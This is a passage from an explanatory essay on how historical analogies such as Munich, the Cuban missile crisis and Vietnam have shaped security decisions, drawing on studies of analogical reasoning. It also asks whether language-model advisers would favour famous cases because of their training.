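# Historical Analogies in AI Advice on National Security Decisions

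## What a historical analogy does in a decision, and what is being asked about AI

A historical analogy is an inference that because a present situation resembles a past event in some ways, it will resemble it in others. Leaders and their advisers use such analogies to make sense of crises that are new to them. In April 2025, for example, President Donald Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory for peace with Russia. Opponents compared the proposal to the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in return for promises he did not keep. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), a commentary from an Australian security think tank, accepts that the opponents may have been right, but says that "this is like Munich" is an argument that needs defending, even though it sounds like a description.

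*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that US national security bodies have begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An official could describe an unfamiliar crisis to such a model and ask what to do. The questions are whether the model's advice would rely on comparisons with Munich, Cuba or Vietnam, as human advice so often does, and whether that would make the advice worse.

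### From a remembered case to a recommendation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q too, or something similar. In security advice, S is the past event, T is the present crisis, and Q is usually the outcome of the past event. The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true, because S and T also differ, and one of those differences may affect whether T has Q.

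The following fictional example is adapted from stories written for the experiments in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993). Zerdia is a small country that makes the world's smartest computers. Its warlike neighbour, Gagrach, fires missiles at it, but they are badly aimed and miss. Zerdia's government decides that Gagrach wants the computers, and asks an adviser whether to sell Gagrach some in exchange for a promise never to attack again.

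The first step is retrieval, in which the adviser remembers a source case, perhaps another small country that sold advanced machines to a hostile neighbour for the same promise. The second is mapping, in which the adviser matches the parts and causes of the old case to those of the new one, so that the seller stands for Zerdia, the buyer for Gagrach and the machines for the computers. The third is inference. The adviser reasons that Zerdia should not sell, because the earlier buyer used the machines to guide its missiles in a surprise attack and Gagrach will do the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds a last step, evaluation, in which the reasoner checks that the inference contradicts nothing already known about the target case and bears on the decision. People do not always take these steps in order, and they can skip the last one.

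The remembered sale has much surface similarity to Zerdia's problem, meaning likeness in names, places, actors or vocabulary. Structural similarity is likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome, and here it depends on why Gagrach attacked. If Gagrach wanted only the computers, a sale removes the motive. The best source case might then contain no missiles. In the original experiment, it was a story about a hawk who gave some feathers to a hunter whose arrows had none, after which the hunter left hawks alone. But if Gagrach wants to conquer Zerdia and is held back only by bad aim, the same visible facts support the opposite advice, because a sale would supply the accuracy it lacks.

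People are much better at judging structural similarity than at remembering cases that have it. In the first experiment by Gentner and colleagues, 30 students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read 18 new ones and wrote down any old ones they were reminded of. They recalled the old story 78% of the time when the new one shared its characters and events but not its causal plot, and 44% of the time when the plot matched but the characters did not. The same students then rated how well one story would let them draw conclusions about the other. They gave the surface matches 2.80 on a five-point scale and the structural matches 4.40. The instructions had warned them about superficial resemblances, which could have skewed the ratings. The researchers dropped the warning in a follow-up, and the difference between what people remember and what they consider sound appeared across the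 paper's experiments.

In a later study by Trench and Minervino, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, participants had to persuade someone, which is a little closer to giving advice. They could draw on popular films they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the relevant film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the two shared only underlying relations.

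These findings are not evidence about security advice, because the participants were recalling material about hawks and dinosaurs, not advising a government about war. The encyclopedia also gives two reasons why officials' analogies may be better than the findings suggest. In ordinary life, things that look alike often work alike, and people with expertise in a field get better at retrieving cases by structure alone.

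### Munich, Cuba and Vietnam

Three cases come up again and again in American and British debate, and the rest of the subject is hard to follow without them.

In September 1938 Hitler threatened a European war unless Germany received the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia with an ethnic German majority. Germany, Italy, Britain and France signed an agreement at Munich that gave it to him, along with its border defences. Czechoslovakia took no part in the talks and gave way under British and French pressure, according to the Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Munich Agreement*. The Anne Frank House's *The Munich Agreement* quotes what Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told the public on his return, "I believe it is peace for our time". Within six months Hitler had taken most of what remained of Czechoslovakia, and within a year he had invaded Poland. The usual lesson is that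 concessions encourage an aggressor, so one should stand firm early. Historians agree on this less than politicians do, and some hold that Germany was already so strong that delaying the war helped Britain and France.

The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval "quarantine" of the island and announced it on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said publicly that he would remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to attack Cuba. He also sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador secretly that the US would soon remove its missiles from Turkey, as the US State Department's Office of the Historian recounts in *The Cuban Missile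 Crisis, October 1962*. Most people drew the lesson that Kennedy stayed firm and the Soviets backed down.

That lesson rests on a doctored record. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) traces it to a December 1962 magazine article by two of Kennedy's confidants, who praised the president's nerve and mocked Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, for wanting to trade missile bases. "Adlai wanted a Munich," they quoted an official as saying. Kennedy had already made the trade, and according to one of the two writers, he edited drafts of the article and left the Munich line in. Historians took about 27 years to establish what had happened. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how scholars have since moved from a story of American victory to one of a draw, reached by luck, that nearly ended in catastrophe. The New Republic's *How John F. Kennedy's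 Appeasement Strategy Averted a Nuclear Holocaust* accordingly draws the opposite of the standard lesson from the crisis: always leave the other side a way out. Khrushchev had got into the crisis partly through an analogy of his own. He had put up with American missiles in Turkey, so he assumed Kennedy would have to put up with Soviet ones in Cuba. Morgan calls this a false analogy because it led Khrushchev to ignore how much Kennedy feared looking weak.

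The United States slid into the Vietnam War in stages. It had supported the government of South Vietnam for years before 3,500 Marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March 1965 to guard an air base against guerrillas (Council on Foreign Relations, *Deployment of Combat Forces to Vietnam*, 2026). The American force grew to more than half a million. The last combat troops left in 1973, and the communist North won the war in 1975. When the Council, a US think tank, surveyed historians of American foreign relations in late 2023, 47% of the responses listed the 1965 deployment among the country's worst foreign policy decisions. Only the 2003 invasion of Iraq ranked worse in its *Worst Decisions Results*. (Kennedy's handling of Cuba ranked tenth among the best.) The usual lesson is to respect the limits of American power and stay out of distant wars that outside force cannot settle. *History and Foreign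 Policy*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, points out that some hawks see the same defeat, and the atrocities that followed it in the region, as a reason to use American power more assertively.

The standard lessons conflict. An adviser who starts from Munich will tell Zerdia to refuse the sale. One who starts from the full record of Cuba may tell it to hand over a few machines quietly and let Gagrach save face. Real governments have used both kinds of analogy at once. Munich and Vietnam both pervaded President George H. W. Bush's approach to the Gulf War of 1990–91, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The choice of source case can come close to determining the policy. Anyone who had reasoned strictly from Munich in October 1962 would have rejected the concession that helped end the crisis.

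### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model produces text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage, including a description of a crisis followed by a request for advice.

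A model's supply of source cases differs from a person's. The Strategist lists four sources from which policymakers draw analogies (study, tradition, memory and experience) and considers personal experience and vicarious memory by far the most common. A model has no war service or memories of a predecessor to draw on. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) notes that where a person searches memory, a model uses its training data and occasionally a knowledge base it can query. Writing about Cuba includes both decades of heroic early accounts and later corrections, so a model trained on both could produce either.

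The next stage is preference training, in which human or automated raters compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones the raters prefer. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) describes the best-known version, reinforcement learning with human feedback, as a safety technique for aligning models with human instructions. Preference training changes which answers a model is likely to give, which can include how likely its answers are to mention history.

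A model normally writes its answer by drawing each next piece of text at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Developers can adjust how often it draws less likely pieces. The same question can therefore produce Munich on one run and Suez on the next. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis-simulation prompt, or running it again, changed the decisions models made. That finding concerns decisions, but analogies can vary in the same way, so a single chatbot answer doesn't show which analogy a model usually gives.

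The training cutoff is the date after which a model has seen no training text. When an official asks about a new crisis, the target case therefore has to come from the official's description or from documents supplied with it, while the source case will usually come from training. Researchers can also use the cutoff in tests. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) followed models through the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after their cutoffs, so the models could not simply repeat what they had learned about how it went. Older crises are harder to use this way because a model may be repeating analogies that commentators have already made, such as the many comparisons of Ukraine to Munich.

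### Four separate questions

"Do AI advisers misuse history?" bundles together several things that need different evidence:

1. Do models favour famous cases?
2. Do the cases they offer fit the crisis badly?
3. Do the analogies change what the model recommends?
4. Are the errors the same ones people make?

A famous case is an event that public writing mentions so often that most educated readers can name it. Any count of how often models mention such cases depends on how the question was put. A spontaneous analogy is one the model offers unasked, and a prompted analogy is one it gives when asked for a parallel. For people, the gap between the two is large. Gentner and colleagues recount a series of studies in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding flesh. The solution is to aim several weak beams at it from different sides. About 10%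 found this on their own, and about 30% did after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort from several directions. With a hint that the story might help, about 75% did. People remembered the story, but most did not think to use it without the hint. Likewise, a model that names an apt parallel on request may never mention it when asked only for advice.

A famous analogy can also fit well. Suppose a model answers Zerdia's question with Munich, one of the most famous cases. Munich may still be a good choice, because the Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border defences, so conceding it made the next attack easier, just as guidance computers would for Gagrach. To call the analogy bad, one has to show that its causes differ from those in Zerdia's case, or that a less famous case matches them better.

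An analogy that fits badly may also do no harm, if the model would have given the same advice without it. Human advisers also add analogies to advice they have already settled on. The Strategist suggests that people who use historical analogies have typically made up their minds beforehand, although it also cites the scholar Yuen Foong Khong, who holds that analogies help leaders understand a situation, evaluate it and predict the results of their actions. Researchers can test which is true of a model by giving it the same crisis many times, with the analogy present, absent or replaced by another, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

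Comparing a model's errors with people's requires knowing what people do with the same material. In laboratory studies, people tend to recall cases that resemble the present one on the surface, but judge an analogy by whether the underlying causes match. A model could differ by easily producing cases that look dissimilar but match well, and then misjudging the causes or getting the facts of the old case wrong. If a model suggests Munich for the same superficial reasons that an official thought of it, the official will take the answer as a second opinion even though it adds little independent judgment. If their errors differ, each has some chance of catching the other's.

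## How human policymakers misuse historical analogies

The American decision to fight a ground war in Vietnam is the best-documented case of leaders reasoning from history. Aides took notes at the main meetings of 1965, officials argued in long memoranda, and many of them later gave interviews. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used these records to ask whether the "lessons of history" that officials kept citing shaped their choices or only helped to justify them. He concluded that leaders do think with analogies, and that this usually goes badly.

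### Three analogies and the Vietnam decisions of 1965

According to Khong, an analogy can help decision-makers in six ways. It can help them define the kind of situation they face, judge how much is at stake and find a response. It can also help them compare possible responses by predicting whether each would succeed, judging whether it would be morally right and identifying its dangers.

President Lyndon Johnson did several of these in a note to himself, which Khong (2021) quotes in *Beware of Munich*: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Johnson treats the war in South Vietnam as aggression by an expanding power, puts the rest of the region at stake and rules out concessions. Munich was much less useful for the remaining tasks. Britain and France did not fight in 1938, so the case provides no evidence about whether fighting would have worked or how much harm it would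 have done. Khong thinks this gap is part of the analogy's appeal. Whether firmness would have stopped Hitler is unproven, so policymakers can assume whatever outcome they expect.

Officials turned to the Korean War for predictions. Communist North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950. American-led forces drove the invaders out, advanced into the North, and then met a huge Chinese army. The war ended in 1953 roughly where it had started. Johnson's advisers concluded that American troops could save a southern ally from a communist north, and that pushing the north too hard could bring China in.

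Khong argues that the Korea analogy explains the form of the Vietnam War as well as the decision to fight it. Johnson's options in July 1965 included withdrawing, holding at about 75,000 troops, and greatly expanding the war with a reserve call-up and much heavier bombing. He sent more troops but did not call up the reserves, and he kept the bombing gradual. The Munich analogy can explain why he rejected withdrawal, but it fits the harshest options at least as well as the one he chose. Fear of provoking another Chinese intervention like the one in 1950 explains why he stopped short of those options.

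A third analogy supported withdrawal. In 1954 Vietnamese forces under communist leadership besieged and captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and France gave up the war. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought the Americans were heading the same way. Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) reproduces a memorandum in which McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered him. Bundy pointed out that France had spent seven years trying to restore colonial rule against a movement for national independence, which was not what the United States was doing. This difference was real, but Ball was worried about whether a foreign army could defeat guerrillas with local support, and America's better motives did not answer that question.

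Ball also challenged the Korean analogy. In an October 1964 memorandum, he noted that in Korea the United States had had a United Nations mandate, many allies, a stable government to defend and a conventional invasion to repel. South Vietnam had a series of shaky governments and an insurgency with roots in its own population. Policymakers therefore had the important differences in writing before they made the big decisions.

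The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* for 21 July 1965 record officials arguing from conflicting analogies. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, opposed a diplomatic move, saying it would "harden the enemy", and compared hesitation over Vietnam with indolence at Munich. Ball used Korea to argue that Americans would tire of the war, showing Johnson a chart of how public support had fallen as casualties rose during the Korean War. Supporters of intervention also used Korea, as evidence that it could work.

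Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, also warned him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson did not listen. Khong puts the death toll at more than 50,000 American soldiers and millions of Vietnamese.

### The first case to mind, at Suez and elsewhere

Two older books offer a general explanation. The historian Ernest May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) found that policymakers seize on the first comparison that occurs to them and do not test whether it applies, according to the summary in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024). In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why one event comes to mind and not another. He argued that people learn most from events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and from events with large consequences for their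 own country. They also learn the outcome better than the cause, so when a war follows a concession, they conclude that concessions lead to war, whether or not that concession caused it.

The British government's behaviour in 1956 fits this account closely. In July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, called him "an Asiatic Mussolini". Anthony Eden, the prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that Nasser needed to be stopped as Hitler should have been. Eden had been foreign secretary until early 1938, and The Strategist identifies him as one of the few users of the Munich analogy with first-hand experience of the period. That autumn, Britain and France attacked Egypt alongside Israel. They withdrew after the United States opposed the operation and put pressure on the pound.

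Britain had faced a much closer parallel to Suez only five years earlier, when Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, whose refinery stood at Abadan. Britain tried to reverse the move and failed humiliatingly, partly because the Americans would not back it. Both crises involved a nationalised asset, a nationalist government with popular support and a British plan that depended on Washington. Yet Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The pitfalls of hindsight* that neither Eden, Macmillan, their colleagues nor the Foreign Office as a whole appears to have given Abadan any thought.

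Bennett relies on the absence of Abadan from the record, but ministers may have remembered it without anyone writing it down. Abadan also had more than one possible lesson. In 1953 British and American intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who had carried out the nationalisation. A minister who recalled the whole story might have concluded that such leaders can be removed, provided the Americans help. Even that lesson would have warned Eden that he needed American help.

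Officials outside security policy make similar mistakes. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May describe the American swine flu programme of 1976. Early that year a flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which was then estimated to have killed about half a million Americans. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget office to expect a million deaths. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire country. No pandemic followed, and officials suspended the programme in December, after roughly 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis.

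The virus's resemblance to the 1918 strain gave scientists a reason to prepare, but not a way to predict what would happen. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were more recent and milder, and doctors in 1976 could treat the pneumonia that follows flu with antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 lacked. Neustadt and May also fault the officials for not separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it to people. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus showed signs of spreading, but waiting seemed reckless to officials who had 1918 in mind.

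All these officials had a fairly obvious precedent. Lynch (2002), in *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis*, reviews a book in which the political scientist David Patrick Houghton asks how decision-makers reason about a problem that "seems almost entirely novel in character". His case is the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979 when students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Houghton argues that analogies can play a crucial part even when a problem seems new. President Jimmy Carter's officials regarded the crisis as unique but still drew on a wide range of past events to understand it and find a way out.

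During the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter's advisers drew on different analogies that matched their disagreement over policy. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought of the *Pueblo*, an American ship whose crew North Korea held for eleven months in 1968 and released after negotiations. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought of Entebbe, where Israeli commandos rescued hostages from a Ugandan airport in 1976. But the Tehran hostages were in the middle of a large, hostile city, far from any airport that American forces could use. Carter eventually tried a rescue, which collapsed in the Iranian desert with eight servicemen dead. The administration had considered several cases, so having more analogies to choose from doesn't guarantee choosing a good one.

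The Iranian students were also reasoning by historical analogy. Middle East Quarterly's *US Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (2006), another review of the book, notes that Houghton treats their motives as a separate puzzle. *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006) argues that fear of "another 1953" was especially decisive in the students' thinking. The deposed shah had just entered the United States for medical treatment, and they suspected a second American plot to restore him.

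### Did the analogies shape the decisions or decorate them?

Many scholars doubt that any of this reasoning mattered. They see history as a "grab bag" from which leaders pick whatever supports a choice they have made for other reasons. Hemmer's *Which Lessons Matter* examines American policy in the Tehran crisis and in the later Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. Hemmer finds that analogies played somewhat different roles in the two cases. He argues more broadly that analogies can change what leaders think their interests are, as well as help them pursue fixed interests. For instance, an analogy can make the fate of a few hostages look like a test of the presidency.

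The grab-bag view has good evidence behind it, including some from Vietnam. Jeffrey Record, who thinks historical analogy has played a significant role in American foreign policy since 1945, also recognises domestic politics as a rival explanation for the decisions of 1965. Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, develops that explanation in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*. Johnson was trying to get the Great Society, his programme of social legislation, through Congress. He believed his opponents would be able to wreck it if he lost South Vietnam or openly asked for a large war. Bator had no direct role in Vietnam policy, but he knew Johnson's methods well and spent months reading Bundy's private papers.

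Khong replies that officials used the same analogies in secret meetings and private memoranda, where they had no public to win over, as they did in their speeches. He adds that the justification theory can explain why a president mentions Munich but not why he chose one level of escalation over another, which the Korean analogy does explain.

The first half of the reply is sound but limited, because a closed meeting also has an audience. Lodge was trying to persuade a president who had not made a final decision, and he would have had reason to mention Munich even if he had reached his own view in some other way. Johnson's scribbled note is better evidence because he had nobody to impress, though a politician may well rehearse on paper.

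The second half runs into Bator. Someone who fears Chinese intervention will avoid calling up reserves and bombing heavily. Someone who fears a great debate in Congress will also avoid calling up reserves, and will keep the war as quiet as possible. Both accounts predict roughly what Johnson did, so his choice can't decide between them. (He could of course have had both fears.)

Leaders can apply the same historical lesson and still make opposite decisions. When French forces were losing in Vietnam in 1954, Dwight Eisenhower recalled the failure to stop "Hirohito, Mussolini, and Hitler" in time. *Legacy of the Pacific War* (Denmark, 2020) argues that this frame led Americans to see the insurgents as tools of China and the Soviet Union, and calls the misuse of analogy a key driver of the later war. Yet Eisenhower did not send American forces to save the French, while Johnson, who also applied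 the lesson of the 1930s to Vietnam, did send troops. If the analogy affected both men, it shaped their view of the enemy, and something else determined how far each would go.

*Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) tested statistically whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected how members of Congress decided on war with Iraq in January 1991. Party and ideology explained the decisions better, and the analogies looked like justifications added afterwards. This is the strongest quantitative evidence for sceptics who doubt that analogies shape decisions. But the legislators were voting in public on a proposal from the president, after months of debate. A few officials working out what to propose in the first week of a crisis need analogies more for guidance and less for public justification than those legislators did.

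Records can establish who mentioned which case, when, to whom and whether anyone objected, but not what Johnson would have done if Munich had never happened. Testing whether an analogy changes a decision requires an experiment that gives people the same crisis with different historical comparisons.

### Experiments on analogies and the use of force

In a classic experiment, the third study of *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich had 42 political science undergraduates read about a fictional crisis and recommend what the United States should do. A small democracy faced an aggressive neighbour and had asked for help. The predicament was essentially the same for every student, but Gilovich varied details that had no bearing on it. Some students read of refugees escaping in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, while others read of refugees in small boats and a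 briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after President Johnson's secretary of state. The students given the Second World War details recommended a more forceful response than those given the Vietnam details.

How refugees travel and what a building is called do not affect the neighbour's strength or aims, so the students had no good reason to treat the two versions differently. Gilovich found the same weakness in people with far more experience of their subject, which makes it harder to blame on student ignorance. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

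Of the experiments on people, this one most closely tests whether incidental details can steer security advice towards a particular war. But it is small and more than forty years old, and the participants were not officials and faced no pressure. It supports the claim that surface cues can shift a recommendation, but we can't infer from it how large the shift would be in a real government, where colleagues might object.

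During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, politicians and journalists constantly compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, so people didn't have to make the connection to the past for themselves, as Gilovich's students had. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush*, used this to study mapping by itself. On the two days after the war began, they told 122 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles to assume that Saddam matched Hitler, and asked them to find Second World War counterparts for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush.

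The two sensible matches for Bush are Franklin Roosevelt, which makes the America of 1991 the America of the 1940s, and Winston Churchill, who led the early resistance to Hitler, which makes the United States Britain. Of the 42 students whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 34 kept leader and country together in one of these two ways. The choice also affected the other roles. Among students who matched the United States with its earlier self and also found a match for Saudi Arabia, half matched Saudi Arabia with Britain, while none of those who had already used Britain for the United States did so.

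In the second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war. All four were accurate, but they stressed different people and countries. A history centred on Roosevelt and America led most of its readers to cast Bush as Roosevelt, and one centred on Churchill and Britain led most to cast him as Churchill. The researchers wrote the other two histories to produce mixed answers, such as Bush as Churchill with the United States as itself, but these mostly failed. Students matched Bush to the leader the text emphasised and changed the country to fit. Of the 50 students who gave a single clear match for both Bush and the United States, 88% chose a leader and his own country.

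Spellman and Holyoak reproduced the pattern with a computer program called ACME. It takes two lists of statements, such as "Iraq attacked Kuwait" and "Germany attacked Poland", and sets up the possible pairings between them. Pairings that fit together strengthen each other, so Iraq as Germany supports Kuwait as Poland. Competing pairings, such as Kuwait as Poland and Kuwait as Austria, weaken each other. The program adjusts the strengths until they stop changing. For each of the four histories, the winning pairings matched the students' most common or second most common answers. However, the researchers wrote the statements themselves and describe them as rough approximations of what the students knew.

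People are good at making an analogy consistent, which is different from knowing whether it applies. A third of the first group could not find a counterpart for Bush, the United States or both, yet those who could matched people and countries consistently. Accepting that Saddam is Hitler also does not settle what the United States should do. If it is Britain in 1939, it should fight early, but if it is the America of 1939, the precedent is two years of sending supplies. A short, truthful summary was enough to move students from one match to the other. Spellman and Holyoak write that it would be no great exaggeration to say the United States went to war over an analogy, but their experiments tested how students matched people and countries, not whether a particular match made anyone keener on the war.

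Blair, Lendway and Schwartz tested whether citing a historical analogy wins support for a decision. They ran three online survey experiments with 4,444 Americans between April 2023 and June 2024. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response to it. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes strong military action. In another, China builds a base in Panama and the president orders a naval blockade. Some participants also read that the president had cited a historical case (Munich for Taiwan, the Cuban missile crisis for Panama). The control group read about the same policy with no justification.

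Across the three studies, the analogies raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and the share who expected it to succeed by 7.8 points. Favourable ratings of the president's traits, such as competence and knowledge of history, rose the most, by 14.2 points. Quoting history seems to improve the speaker's standing more than the case for the policy.

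Two further results limit the finding. In one scenario, the president ordered a limited strike during a nuclear crisis with Iran and cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to attempt regime change. Neither analogy had a statistically significant effect. Blair and colleagues suggest that both analogies gave reasons against regime change but none for the strike itself. They had also expected the better-known war to persuade more people, but found only mixed evidence that it did. In the final study, participants in the Taiwan scenario read that the president was relying on Munich, gut feeling or the advice of government experts. Munich was more effective than gut feeling but did not differ detectably from expert advice. Much of the benefit may therefore come from offering any respectable reason.

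These findings about audiences show why a leader who has already decided would want an analogy, which supports the sceptics. But an official reading an adviser's memorandum is also a kind of audience.

### When the old case helped

The best-known success is John F. Kennedy's use of the First World War as an analogy during the Cuban missile crisis. Before the crisis, he had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how miscalculation and rigid military plans led Europe into a war in 1914 that its leaders did not want. *Can History Save the World* (Danforth, 2015) recounts that Kennedy told his brother Robert he would not give anyone cause to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*. The analogy encouraged him to leave room for a bargain.

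A second comparison had a similar effect. Opponents of an air strike on the missile sites objected that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor, with the United States in Japan's role. Blair and colleagues cite research by Dominic Tierney showing that Kennedy's moral view of Pearl Harbor affected which military responses he preferred. In Khong's terms, the analogy helped Kennedy judge whether an option was morally right, separately from whether it would work.

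Tuchman's book may not deserve the credit, since Kennedy had plenty of other reasons to avoid a nuclear war. Many historians also think she was wrong about 1914 and that Germany wanted the war. If they are right, her book was, in the words of a writer Danforth quotes, "one of the most helpful incorrect books of all time". Had Kennedy read one of those historians instead, he might have drawn a lesson about confronting aggressors. An inaccurate account of the past can still lead to good advice, so a good outcome does not prove that the analogy was sound.

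Neville Chamberlain had also been desperate to avoid blundering into another war like that of 1914, but in his case the lesson failed. Danforth points out that his comparison looked more natural than Kennedy's, since it matched Germany with Germany. The two German governments, however, wanted different things. Kennedy's comparison had much less surface similarity, but it captured the danger, present in both 1962 and Tuchman's 1914, that each side could misread the other while military plans ran ahead of the politicians. In Chatham House's *International relations* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye still recommends the case to Americans thinking about China, while warning that some other analogies mislead.

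Nobody knows how often analogies help. Khong reports that specialists in international relations have found that analogies generally lead policymakers astray. But scholars tend to study decisions that turned out badly, and a leader who considers the Munich analogy and rejects it because it does not fit leaves little evidence. Danforth also notes the irony that the case against learning from past events relies on past events.

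### Six errors to look for

The evidence supports a list of six errors. They overlap, and one bad analogy can involve several.

1. **First case to mind.** The adviser uses the first source case that occurs to them without looking for a better one. The evidence is archival and comes mainly from May, with Eden's use of the 1930s as a clear example. None of these experiments measured the order in which people think of cases.

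2. **Surface match.** Names, places or incidental details determine which case the adviser uses, or how strongly it affects the advice. Gilovich's planted details are the best evidence, since he could vary them while holding the strategic problem steady. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers have since disputed the wider claim that people mostly retrieve cases by surface features.

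3. **Ignored differences.** The adviser notices what the two cases share and neglects a difference that affects the outcome. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) gives a telling version of this. It holds that officials were right to see the hand of the major communist powers in Korea, and that their failure lay in overlooking how far the war in Vietnam was a nationalist one with local roots. An adviser can therefore get every fact about the source case right and still make this error.

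4. **Too few cases.** The adviser relies on one or two precedents when others would have suggested something different. Ministers neglected Abadan in 1956, and American health officials gave too little weight to the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Jervis lists the failure to examine a variety of analogies among the reasons that lessons from history mislead. The Strategist blames workload: busy officials rarely learn more history than they absorb from their surroundings, so the same few analogies keep returning.

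5. **Persistence against evidence.** The adviser keeps the analogy after someone has pointed out why it fails. Johnson had Mansfield's warnings and Ball's list of differences, and Munich and Korea survived both. Khong's explanation is psychological: once people have a case in mind, they interpret new information to fit it. Johnson may also have understood the objections perfectly well and had political reasons to go ahead.

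6. **Use as justification.** The adviser has already chosen and adds the analogy to make the choice look better. Taylor and Rourke's study of Congress is the main evidence. Public opinion shows a similar pattern. When Schuman and Corning asked Americans to choose an analogy for the Iraq War, 84% of Democrats picked Vietnam, against 41% of Republicans. Most of these people had presumably settled on a party before they settled on an analogy. This error differs from the other five in that it may leave the advice unchanged. The harm is that everyone else, including the person taking the advice, thinks history supports it.

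## Why a language model might favour famous cases, and why it might not

Unlike Eden, a language model has no memories of the 1930s, so if it also favours Munich, the cause must lie in its training or in the prompt. Four causes are plausible: how often a case appears in the training text, commentary that already links new crises to old ones, preference training, and incidental wording in the prompt. All four are hypotheses when applied to historical analogies. Researchers have measured some of these mechanisms, but with material such as poems, metaphors and the names of US states. None of the studies below counted the analogies in security advice.

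### Frequency in the training text

Training makes a model better at producing whatever recurs in its text, so a case that appears in millions of passages should come up more readily than one that appears in a few hundred. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested a related idea on OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all the training text. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the text's 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then gave the models pairs of names and asked which was more popular. The resulting rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

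Those figures overstate the support for the hypothesis, because the sample contained only the most and least frequent names of each type. Among the frequent names alone, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.51, and these are more relevant to a choice between Munich and Suez, since both names are frequent. The researchers also did not study events, which they left to future work. And a model can rate Munich as better known without recommending it as an analogy.

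Rare cases have a further disadvantage. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance falls nonlinearly as a topic becomes rarer, and that the failures often take the form of invented facts. Training a model to avoid such errors could push it further towards well-documented cases. The written record also covers some countries far more than others. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall world events, draws on Wikipedia's retrospective pages for each country. For 2015 to 2025, these pages list many times more events for the United States and Britain than for the average country, and very few for most African countries.

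To test the explanation, researchers could take several past events that historians judge equally good matches for a new crisis, count how often each appears in an open model's training text, and see which ones the model uses. If the model doesn't use the more frequent ones more often, the explanation is wrong.

### Commentary that already makes the comparison

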